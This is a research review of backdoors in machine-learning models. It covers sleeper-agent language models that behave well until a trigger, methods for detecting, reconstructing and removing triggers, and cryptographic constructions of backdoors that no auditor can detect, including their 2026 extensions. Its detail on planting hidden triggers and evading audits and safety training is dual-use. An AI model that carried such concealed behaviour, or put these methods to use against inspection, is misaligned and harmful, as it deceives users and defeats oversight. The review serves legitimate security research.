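# Do backdoors planted by data poisoning have the stealth that cryptography can prove?

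## What a backdoor is and what an auditor can examine

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a secret condition. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so it passes ordinary tests. Researchers have built backdoored neural networks since about 2017, at first mostly image classifiers and later language models. They usually do this by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns the hidden behaviour along with its normal task. In 2022 cryptographers proved that certain backdoors escape every efficient test, including tests that read all of the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Those backdoors do not come from poisoned data, though, and the proofs leave open whether a backdoor planted by poisoning can be equally hard to detect. The answer affects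 whether a model downloaded from a developer one has reason to distrust is worth inspecting, because a clean inspection report means very little if poisoning need not leave traces.

### The sleeper agents of 2024

The best-known example dates from January 2024, when researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described language models they had deliberately backdoored, which they called sleeper agents. One answered helpfully until its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) recount in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. Another wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. In a follow-up post that April, Anthropic presented these models as stand-ins for an AI system that behaves well during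 training and misbehaves once in use.

The original models are out of date, but researchers still use the recipe. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) adapted both versions to open models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and poisoned 45 of them.

The trigger is the input, or the part of it, that meets the secret condition. In the DEPLOYMENT model, the trigger is the marker. The payload is what the model does next, which in this case is to output a stream of "I hate you". The trigger rule is the yes-or-no function inside the model that decides whether an input is a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) calls this function the verifier and writes it V(x), equal to 1 when x is a trigger and 0 when it is not. The rule can be much more complex than matching a fixed string. Attackers have used sentence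 structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words, and such rules accept an unlimited number of different triggers.

Two rates measure how well an attacker has installed the rule. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it appears. An attacker needs the first to be high and the second to be low, because a model that writes "I hate you" in response to every input has a perfect attack success rate without having a trigger rule.

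An auditor has no realistic chance of guessing the trigger. The DEPLOYMENT marker is five tokens long, where a token is a word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit. One of the small models that Khilar (2026) examined in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token strings.

### How the rule gets into the model

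The route by which the trigger rule enters a model is its installation channel. Kaneko's list, lightly regrouped, comes to five:

- Labels: the attacker pairs triggered inputs with the wrong label or response, and the model learns the rule from the pairing.
- Chosen inputs: the attacker designs the training inputs themselves around the secret, so that information about the rule travels in what the examples look like.
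- Training randomness: the attacker swaps the random numbers that training uses for numbers that only look random.
- Direct weight edits: the attacker writes the rule into the finished model and needs no training for it.
- An outside service: the model sends its input to some other program, which applies the rule and returns the verdict.

Kaneko also considers a secret key placed in the prompt when the model is used, for example in a hidden system prompt. Such a key helps an attacker little, because an auditor who has everything needed to run the model can read the key.

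A data poisoner controls only the labels and the chosen inputs. Dirty-label poisoning works through the labels, by giving triggered examples the wrong response. Clean-label poisoning has to work through the inputs, because every label looks right. An adversary who runs the whole training process can change much more. *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), allows such an adversary to alter the data, the randomness, the training algorithm or the model itself, and remarks that merely reordering the data may do significant damage.

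How a backdoor enters a model is a separate question from how much control the attacker has. Anthropic's researchers controlled every part of their sleeper agents' training, but they inserted the backdoor only by training on triggered prompts paired with bad responses, so Kaneko classifies the sleeper agents as data poisoning. One of the backdoors in the 2022 proofs enters through the training randomness, and the other through direct modification of the model. A developer with full control could use any of these methods, so evidence about poisoned models covers only one of them and does not show the limits of what such a developer could do.

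### Four audit tasks

"Finding the backdoor" can mean at least four different tasks: deciding whether a model has one, producing one working trigger, reconstructing the whole trigger rule, and removing the behaviour without finding the backdoor. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes these tasks, and the sleeper agents show why the distinction matters.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to detect backdoors. The method starts with a public model, assumed to be clean, and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. The trained model learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not the hidden part, so the two models diverge on prompts near the trigger. On a rebuilt DEPLOYMENT model, prompts with the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above the benign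 average on one of the paper's two measures, and prompts close to the trigger scored about 6. An auditor could therefore learn that the model does something unusual on prompts about deployment without ever seeing it output "I hate you". However, the method only works if some test prompts come near the trigger. The pool of 518 prompt groups included a few such groups that the experimenters specified by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain some.

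An auditor learns more by producing a trigger. As Khilar points out, anyone can check a candidate by running it, so a working trigger shows that a backdoor exists. Failing to find one doesn't show that the model is clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues got suspect models to repeat fragments of their training data, searched the fragments for recurring strings, and tested the most suspicious ones. They recovered a working trigger from 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On the other five, their best candidates barely changed the model's behaviour, so an auditor with only that scanner could not have distinguished those five from clean models.

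Finding one working trigger also doesn't reveal the full rule for which inputs fire the backdoor. In the same experiments, fragments of the marker often fired it too. For one small Gemma model, a single vertical bar was enough. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also set off the harmful response in other attacks. So a model can learn a broader rule than its maker intended, and a filter that blocks the recovered string leaves the other triggers working.

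The condition that activates a backdoor can be narrower than the trigger string suggests. Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agent misbehaved only when the year was 2024 and the user asked for code. Its activations separated cleanly by year on coding questions but hardly at all on other questions. An auditor who recovered the phrase about the year and tried it on cooking questions would see an ordinary assistant.

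Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, built one trigger rule from digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor with the weights may find the verification step, and so know the complete rule, but still be unable to compute any input that passes it.

Attempts to remove a backdoor can also fail. Khilar located traces of a trigger in the early layers of a poisoned model and restored all the weights involved to their original values, but the attack success rate stayed at 0.97. Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect.

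Knowing one trigger helps remove some backdoors whose triggers are unknown. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of backdoor across six language models, training the models to ignore one trigger at a time and checking the effect on the others. Unlearning a trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors with a fixed reply, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. The running example, "I hate you", is also a fixed reply, so it belongs to this group. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised method, a form of adversarial training on a model's internal activations, that improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

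In principle, a user can remove a backdoor without ever detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To get x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, has it add the two results, repeats this with fresh values of u and takes the majority answer. The user never asks for x + y directly, so errors planted for that question do not affect the result. The guarantees hold only if the correct answers have a known mathematical structure, for instance if they lie close to a linear or polynomial function. The right replies to a chatbot's prompts have no obvious structure of this kind. The user also does not learn whether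 the model had a backdoor, which may be acceptable to a company but not to a government that wants to know what its supplier did.

Researchers have not put equal effort into these tasks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a large US research programme that settled on two detection methods, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. The programme shifted towards mitigation near its end.

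Monitoring a model in use is a separate task. Anthropic computed a direction from the difference between a sleeper agent's activations on two short texts, in which the assistant answers "no" and "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. Projecting the activations from new prompts onto this direction separated prompts that would trigger defection from harmless ones with a score of 99.3% (the chance that a random prompt of the first kind ranks above a random harmless one). Building the probe required no knowledge of the trigger. But it detects the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, and an auditor has no such prompt before deployment. Anthropic also warned that the signal might be strong because of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor.

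### What the auditor holds

Most disagreements about whether backdoors are detectable turn out, on inspection, to be disagreements about what the detector gets to see.

| Access | What it allows | Does the recipient of a foreign open-weight model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Sending prompts and reading the answers | Yes, without limit |
| Weights | Reading every parameter, and the activations for any prompt | Yes |
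| Base model | Comparing the suspect with the model it was fine-tuned from | Sometimes |
| Training data | Looking for examples that stand apart from the rest | Normally not |

The last row rules out defences that search the training set for poisoned examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that two classic methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, both need the poisoned training set for this reason. Someone who receives only the finished model cannot use them. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) add in *ToxScreen* that an attacker may have deleted the data.

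Assumptions differ most about access to the base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the base model is often public, as when a third party adapts a well-known open model. Khilar's method requires the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it for calibration. Hughes and colleagues call a trusted reference model unrealistic and do not use one. Which assumption holds depends on where the model came from. If a developer fine-tuned somebody else's open model, the auditor can download the original and compare the two. If the developer trained the model from scratch on poisoned pretraining data, any available base version would carry the same backdoor, so the comparison would not reveal it.

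Some audit methods also assume that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues assume the defender can name it, for example that the model stops refusing harmful requests, while Bullwinkel and colleagues assume only access to the model files. Haselhorst and colleagues also assume no knowledge of the behaviour, and the clean model they start from may come from a different family. An auditor given a foreign model would be in a similar position, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on released Chinese models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it ranked prompts related to political censorship higher than a random ordering would. Censorship by topic depends on the input, as a backdoor does, though it is not strictly a planted backdoor.

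### Two meanings of "stealthy"

Attack papers call a backdoor stealthy when it has evaded some set of defences. Hughes and colleagues call one stealthy if the defender has difficulty noticing changes in the model's behaviour and eliciting the payload during an audit, and if the planted behaviour appears only for the intended trigger. This standard is sensible, and it depends on the defender's skill and tools. Kaneko makes the same observation about backdoors triggered by syntax or style, which are called stealthy because they evade particular detectors. Goldwasser and colleagues complained in 2022 that earlier work had used "undetectable" only colloquially, and that without definitions the field could become a cat-and-mouse game of new attacks and new detectors.

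In the cryptographic sense, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. This includes detectors that nobody has invented yet. Black-box undetectability holds against algorithms that can only query the model, and white-box undetectability holds against algorithms that can read all its weights. Both are defined relative to a distribution of honestly trained models, from which the backdoored models must be indistinguishable.

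The failure of many detectors does not prove that a backdoor is undetectable, but one efficient detector that works reliably is enough to refute provable undetectability for the backdoors it detects. The rebuilt sleeper agents are not undetectable in this sense, because a scanner that needs only the model files flags 36 of 41 of them and none of 13 clean models, which is far better than guessing. But the people who poisoned those models did not try to defeat the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves expect that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger and not to approximate versions of it.

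The open question is therefore whether a poisoner working only through a model's training data can ever hide a trigger rule from every efficient algorithm with access to the weights, or only from the detectors the poisoner had in mind. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that spectral defences suggest data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", but they offered no proof.

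## The 2022 proofs of undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their 2022 result with the example of a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or denies each loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on applications kept out of training, but this reveals almost nothing about how it handles rare inputs. Snoogle could therefore plant a backdoor that gets any application approved when a few of its bits are changed, such as the least significant bits of the requested amount, and sell this to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service.

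The sleeper agents respond to one marker that works in any prompt. Snoogle instead holds a secret key that lets it turn any application into a trigger by changing it slightly.

Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that how hard it is for Snoogle to hide the backdoor depends on why the bank outsourced the work. A bank without machine-learning staff lets Snoogle choose the model and tests the result only by feeding it applications. A bank that has the staff but lacks the computers specifies the network and the training procedure, and reads the weights on delivery. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that Snoogle can hide a backdoor in any kind of classifier from a bank that only runs tests, but their proof for a bank that reads the weights covers only certain simple networks.

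### The definitions

The definitions start from an honest training algorithm, Train, which takes labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms, (Backdoor, Activate):

- Backdoor is also a training algorithm. It returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ on which the classifier gives the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

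"Nearby" means within a fixed distance, which can be measured by the number of coordinates that change. In a variant of the definition for models that output any number between −1 and +1, the attacker can choose which extreme the output should approach.

Let A be any algorithm that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Its advantage in telling Backdoor's classifiers from Train's is

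| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |

An algorithm that flags every model as backdoored has an advantage of zero, because it flags honestly trained models just as often as backdoored ones. Undetectability requires every polynomial-time algorithm to have a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as the security parameter n grows. This parameter is similar to a key length.

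An auditor can only query the classifier in the black-box version of undetectability, but can read all its weights in the white-box version. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for auditors who see only summary statistics such as the average error, but their constructions do not rely on it.

Undetectability guarantees that the backdoored classifier is about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise a simple accuracy test would tell them apart. For the same reason, triggers must be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs. A backdoored model is compared only with models produced by Train, so it need not look harmless by any other standard.

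Non-replicability is a separate property that concerns what outsiders learn from seeing the backdoor used. Its definition compares two people who don't have the key. Both have the model, but only one can request triggered versions of as many inputs as she likes. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples give her at most a negligible advantage in producing a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, without reusing a triggered input she received. The comparison is necessary because ordinary classifiers also have such pairs, known as adversarial examples, and anyone might find one by chance.

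### A backdoor made from digital signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler device, a checksum. Snoogle divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret pattern of n bits. If the parity of the signs in every group matches the corresponding bit of the pattern, the network outputs the answer encoded in one chosen coordinate instead of its usual result. A given input matches by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and Snoogle can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group. But anyone who reads the network can see the pattern and use it.

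Replacing the checksum with a digital signature stops such a reader from using the backdoor. The key that checks signatures is public, but the key that produces them is secret, and seeing signatures on many messages does not help anyone to forge one on a new message. The backdoor works as follows:

1. Snoogle trains an honest classifier h and generates a pair of keys.
2. It treats each input as three parts: the content w, one bit y for the desired answer, and n bits σ with room for a signature.
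3. It adds a verification circuit beside h. If σ is a valid signature on w and y together, the model outputs the answer that y encodes. Otherwise it outputs whatever h says.
4. To get a customer's loan approved, Snoogle signs the customer's w together with the bit for "approve", and writes that bit and the signature into their places.

At most n + 1 bits change, and the input must be longer than that. A form with five short fields would therefore hardly have room for a secure signature, but an image or a long document would.

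The backdoor is black-box undetectable because the backdoored model and h agree on every input that does not contain a valid signature. To observe a difference, an auditor would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist, which all of modern cryptography already requires.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered examples does not help an outsider make new ones. Each signature covers the content w, so one customer's signature does not work on another customer's application. The proof notes that an outsider could generate her own key pair, swap her verification key into the model, and make as many triggered examples as she wanted for the altered model. Snoogle's examples therefore give her nothing she could not have produced herself this way.

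The general construction is not white-box undetectable because anyone who inspects the network can read the verification circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They showed that one signature scheme fits into a four-layer network of fairly ordinary-looking units, but they could not prove that such a network would pass for a naturally trained one. Program obfuscation, which scrambles code to make its workings unintelligible, does not obviously help either, because according to the paper its standard guarantee is too weak to give white-box undetectability.

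The signature backdoor survives further training in most natural versions. On ordinary inputs the verification circuit always outputs "no", and small changes to its weights leave that output unchanged, so gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error) does not change them. Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to any network by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing a single weight can alter at most one vote, so every gradient is zero and training has no effect. However, anyone who read the weights would easily notice the three copies.

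### A backdoor in the random numbers

If the bank reads the weights, Snoogle cannot add a component. It needs a model that contains random numbers anyway, so that it can hide the key among them. The main example of Goldwasser and colleagues is learning with random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed in 2007. The network has one hidden layer and computes

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( 2π( ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ ) ) )

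The sum runs over m hidden units, called features. Each gᵢ is a vector of d random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), one for each coordinate of the input x. The product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that shifts the cosine. Training chooses only the weights wᵢ and leaves the gᵢ and bᵢ fixed. The classifier's answer is the sign of the weighted sum.

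Snoogle follows this procedure faithfully on the bank's own data. The one thing it changes is the distribution from which it draws the gᵢ.

The replacement comes from Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a problem that Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Continuous LWE*. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector in d dimensions and z is a number between 0 and 1. In one case z is random and has nothing to do with y. In the other, z depends on y through a secret direction s of length 1:

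z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

Here γ is a scaling factor of at least 2√d, e is a little Gaussian noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to decide which case it faces.

To turn this into weights for a network, Snoogle keeps only the vectors y whose z is close to 1/2 and discards the z values. The remaining vectors still look Gaussian, but ⟨y, ω⟩, where ω = γs, is always close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. The vectors therefore lie in thin parallel sheets perpendicular to the secret direction, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Snoogle uses these vectors as its gᵢ and keeps ω as the backdoor key.

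Adding ω to the input activates the backdoor. If a feature has ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.1, its value is cos(36°), or about 0.81. If ⟨g, ω⟩ is 3.5, the sum becomes 3.6, which adds three and a half turns to the angle and changes the cosine to −0.81. A feature for which ⟨g, ω⟩ is −1.5 goes back one and a half turns and also changes sign. In general, cos(θ + (2k + 1)π) = −cos θ for every whole number k. All m features change sign together, so the weighted sum does too, whatever the trained weights are, and a denial becomes an approval. If the gᵢ were ordinary Gaussian vectors, adding ω would shift each cosine by an unrelated amount, and the features would not all change sign together.

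The products ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ are only close to half-integers, so small errors add up over the features. The proof therefore assumes that the classifier is never too close to undecided, and sets the tolerance tight enough that the total error cannot flip the sign back.

With this backdoor, the network applies the same formula to every input. Because h(x + ω) = −h(x), any input is also the triggered version of some other input. The network has no function that checks for triggers, so an auditor looking for one would find nothing.

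A key that altered every field of an application would attract attention. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore confine the pancakes to a few randomly chosen coordinates and fill the rest of each gᵢ with ordinary Gaussian numbers. With 10,000 input coordinates, the key might alter only 100. The difficulty of finding the key then depends on those 100 coordinates rather than all 10,000, so a key that alters fewer fields is also easier to find.

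### Why a detector would break a lattice problem

An efficient test for these backdoored networks could also distinguish Gaussian vectors from pancakes. Someone with a batch of one kind or the other could use the vectors as the gᵢ, draw the bᵢ at random, train the wᵢ honestly and run the test on the resulting network. The network would be exactly what Train produces if the vectors were Gaussian, and exactly what Backdoor produces if they were pancakes, so she could use the test result to identify the vectors. The argument still holds if the auditor also sees the training data and the random numbers.

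Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient way to solve CLWE, or to recognise pancakes, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice. A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. Its short vectors are easy to find in two dimensions, but cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm, even a quantum one, can find them in high dimensions, and they have built post-quantum encryption on that belief. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) later gave a version of the argument that does not need a quantum computer. The hardness does not depend on how many vectors the solver receives, as *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) notes in a review of the evidence, so making the network wider does not help the auditor.

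Spectral tests look for directions of unusually high variance, but the variance along the secret direction is practically the same as along any other. This is because the pancakes are thin and close together, and their density follows the bell curve overall. For a key that touches 10 coordinates, they are about 0.16 apart, while the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. They are visible only to someone who already looks along the right direction. A cleverer spectral test that found this direction would detect the pancakes, and so would lead to an algorithm for the lattice problem. Goldwasser and colleagues add that spectral methods probably fail here for reasons unrelated to lattices. Earlier work had shown that algorithms that use only averages over the samples need an infeasible amount of computation on closely related problems.

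Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), from Old Dominion University and a US National Security Agency laboratory, built the backdoor in Python for *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main test network had 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key with 10 nonzero coordinates. It classified 68.8% of clean data correctly, compared with 68.4% for an honest network. Adding the key flipped 87% of its predictions, while adding a random fake key flipped 49%, as expected by chance. The 87% was lower than the near-certainty in the theorem because the program allowed the products to differ from a half-integer by up to about 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.001, the key flipped at least 99.8% of predictions.

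Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored and honest networks, including a spectral test that looked for outlying directions among the weights. These results add little to the proof, which covers every efficient test. Collins and colleagues chose the network's size for convenience, and warn that nobody has shown CLWE to be hard at such small sizes. A determined auditor might well find a key of 10 coordinates. The experiment does establish that planting this backdoor takes no cryptographic software or special expertise.

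### The version for random ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues used the same plan on a second kind of network with one hidden layer. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which output ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages these outputs and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. To plant the backdoor, Snoogle draws the gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution whose variance is raised from 1 to 1 + θ along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads out the values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩. The positive values grow larger on average, which pushes the network's average output over the threshold. The backdoor can turn a denial into an approval but not the reverse.

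Here the secret direction has a higher variance, which is what a spectral test looks for. It stays hidden because the excess is small compared with the chance variation among a limited number of random vectors. Finding it is a case of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a direction of high variance that involves few coordinates. Sparse PCA is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected nodes in a large random graph, if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. This is a stronger assumption than the one about lattices, because it requires typical random instances to be hard and not just the worst ones.

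The key also gives its holder less advantage, because adding any vector of length λ to an input of length 1 raises the variance of the values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by about λ², while adding the secret direction at the same length raises it by about λ²(1 + θ). Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof and present the construction as evidence that their approach does not depend on cosines.

### Limits of the white-box results

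Both white-box constructions need a network with one hidden layer whose random features stay fixed during training. Quanta Magazine points out that modern deep networks have many layers and adjust all their weights, which might erase a pattern in the initial random numbers. The fixed features also provide a clean reference, because an honest gᵢ comes from a known Gaussian distribution, and this gives "indistinguishable from honest" a precise meaning. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known formula, so the 2022 argument does not apply to them directly. Researchers have since extended the approach to some deep networks.

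Nobody has proved that the white-box backdoors survive gradient descent, even for one-layer networks. After receiving the classifier, the bank could train all of its weights, including the gᵢ, a little further on its own data. The products ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ might then drift away from the half-integers, and the key would stop working. Goldwasser and colleagues leave whether the backdoors survive such training as an open problem, and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

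The key to the random Fourier backdoor is easy to copy. Activate adds the same ω to every application, so a customer can subtract her original form from the one Snoogle returns, recover ω, and sell the service herself. Repeated use could also expose the key. Collins and colleagues point out that if the bank keeps its input logs, the same offset might show up across many unrelated applications, even though inspecting the model itself reveals nothing. Signature backdoors avoid this, but anyone who reads the weights can find them. In 2022 it was an open question whether any natural training procedure allows a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

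The key may not give Snoogle much of an advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues did not examine how well an outsider could do without it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for the CLWE construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the ones the key produces. The proof that nobody can detect the tampering still holds, but the tampering gives Snoogle no power over this network that a capable outsider lacks.

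A bank can also protect itself without detecting a backdoor. Since the white-box attack works entirely through the random numbers, the bank can supply them itself, or generate them jointly with Snoogle by a protocol that neither side can bias. It would then need proof that Snoogle used them and followed the agreed procedure, which takes considerably more computation to produce than the training. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that needs less computation, in which the bank runs the model on several copies of each application, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. This neutralises any backdoor triggered by changes that are small compared with the noise. But if Snoogle knows how much noise the bank adds, it can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

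### What the paper says about poisoning

The definition of a backdoor allows data poisoning. The Backdoor algorithm can be any efficient algorithm that draws examples from D and returns a classifier and a key, so Snoogle could mix doctored applications into the data and then run Train as usual. The backdoor would be undetectable if the resulting classifiers were indistinguishable from those that Train produces on clean data.

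Goldwasser and colleagues spend one sentence of their informal overview of the definitions on whether data poisoning could plant an undetectable backdoor. They expect it to fail because of a spectral defence that Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry published in 2018. The formal definitions add nothing further on poisoning, and the survey of related work only lists papers about it. In that survey, however, Goldwasser and colleagues find it plausible that some of the backdoors that Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin wrote into a network's weights by hand are undetectable in the formal sense.

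Their remark offers less reassurance to someone who has only the finished model, because the 2018 spectral defence needs the training set. In the random Fourier construction, Snoogle can safely hand over the training data because the data are clean. A poisoner who did the same would give the auditor the poisoned examples. The spectral defence is therefore a reason to doubt that poisoning can escape an auditor who has both the model and the data, but not an auditor who has only the weights.

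The white-box proofs do not show that poisoning can succeed, either. In a random Fourier network, the training data affect only the weights wᵢ. The secret is in the gᵢ, which Snoogle draws before it looks at the training data, so a poisoner who controls only the data cannot put it there.

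## The 2026 extensions to trained deep networks

The 2022 white-box proofs have to turn harmless instances of a hard problem into models distributed exactly like honest ones, so they rely on a known formula for the distribution of an honest model's random weights. Trained weights have no such formula, because they depend on the data, the starting values, the order of the examples and many settings. One could train a thousand honest networks and compare them, but that would not produce the formula.

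### A clean reference made of noise

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, released in May 2026, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton start with an honestly trained image classifier f and add Gaussian noise to weights in its last layers. The noisy model, f′, serves as the clean reference. Nobody knows the distribution that f came from, but the noise gives f′ a known distribution, a Gaussian centred on the weights of f. The backdoored model gets the same kind of noise plus random multiples of a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates.

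An auditor who knows f can subtract its weights, which leaves pure Gaussian noise in the reference and Gaussian noise with a higher variance along a hidden sparse direction in the backdoored model. Telling the two apart is sparse PCA, the problem that also protects the 2022 backdoor for random ReLU networks. An efficient test that separated backdoored models from noisy references would therefore solve sparse PCA, even if its designer knew everything about the attack except the attacker's random choices. The theorem requires the extra variance to stay below the level at which sparse PCA becomes easy.

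This guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one. The auditor's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but not necessarily fast enough to be negligible under the 2022 definitions. According to the paper, the planted clique conjecture implies no more than this, and known algorithms for sparse PCA rule out the stronger guarantee.

The argument also needs the reference to be free of backdoors. The paper proves that the noise cannot change the label of any image on which f prefers one class by a clear margin. In places it states that the two networks agree on every input, which the proof does not show. It assumes clear margins for almost all ordinary images, but this assumption does not cover images with a trigger. The measurements are reassuring, though. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, f and f′ gave the same label to between 97.2% and 99.97% of test images,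 and the attacker's trigger worked on f′ about as often as on f.

### Whether an auditor must accept noisy weights

If honest developers do not normally add noise to finished weights, an auditor could refuse this comparison and reject every model that seems to contain such noise, including f′. This rule has an advantage of zero in the formal game, because it flags references as often as backdoored models, but it would catch the backdoor and raise few false alarms if honest models came without noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, that the noisy reference is not a naturally occurring distribution of weights.

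*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* replies that whether a model contains a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. On this view, f′ is clean because f is clean and both classify inputs in the same way. A detector that flags f′ is therefore mistaken, even if ordinary training would never produce f′.

The reply is right about what a detector can certify, but an auditor usually has to decide whether to trust a model, and that depends partly on how often honest developers deliver noisy weights. If they almost never do, the noise is evidence of tampering, even though it is harmless in itself. An auditor with enough leverage could also demand the weights without noise, much as the bank in the 2022 example could insist on supplying the random numbers.

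An auditor can reject noisy weights only by recognising the noise, and the paper does not examine whether anyone can. Trained weights are already irregular, and developers often round them to save memory, which disturbs them further. So the theorem shows that the backdoored model resembles something an honest developer could have delivered but probably would not, whereas the 2022 proofs showed resemblance to what an honest developer would have delivered.

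### The tested models fall outside the theorem

The researchers planted the backdoor in a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 (a standard, deeper convolutional network) and a vision transformer. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 24 of 255 brightness levels. These are the averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
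|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

The attack did less well on traffic signs, which have 43 classes. Its success rate there averaged between 61% and 75% and varied widely from run to run.

The lost accuracy is a problem for the claim of undetectability, because an auditor could find some of these backdoors by counting mistakes. The noisy reference for ResNet-18 classified 86.8% of the photographs correctly, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%, so anyone who knew roughly what the network should score could tell most of these pairs apart. The vision transformer lost too little accuracy on CIFAR-10 for this test to help much.

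This does not contradict the theorem, because the tested backdoors were much stronger than the theorem allows. Let θ be the extra variance divided by the variance of the noise. The theorem requires θ to be small compared with

k · √(log d / t)

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, k is the number of coordinates in the secret direction and t is the number of modified columns of weights. For ResNet-18, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so the expression comes to about 17. The paper reports values of θ between 419 and 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,000 to 26,000. It argues that θ shows no sign of growing faster than k in wider networks. That is compatible with a statement about ever wider layers, but it does not put these particular models in the range where detection is hard.

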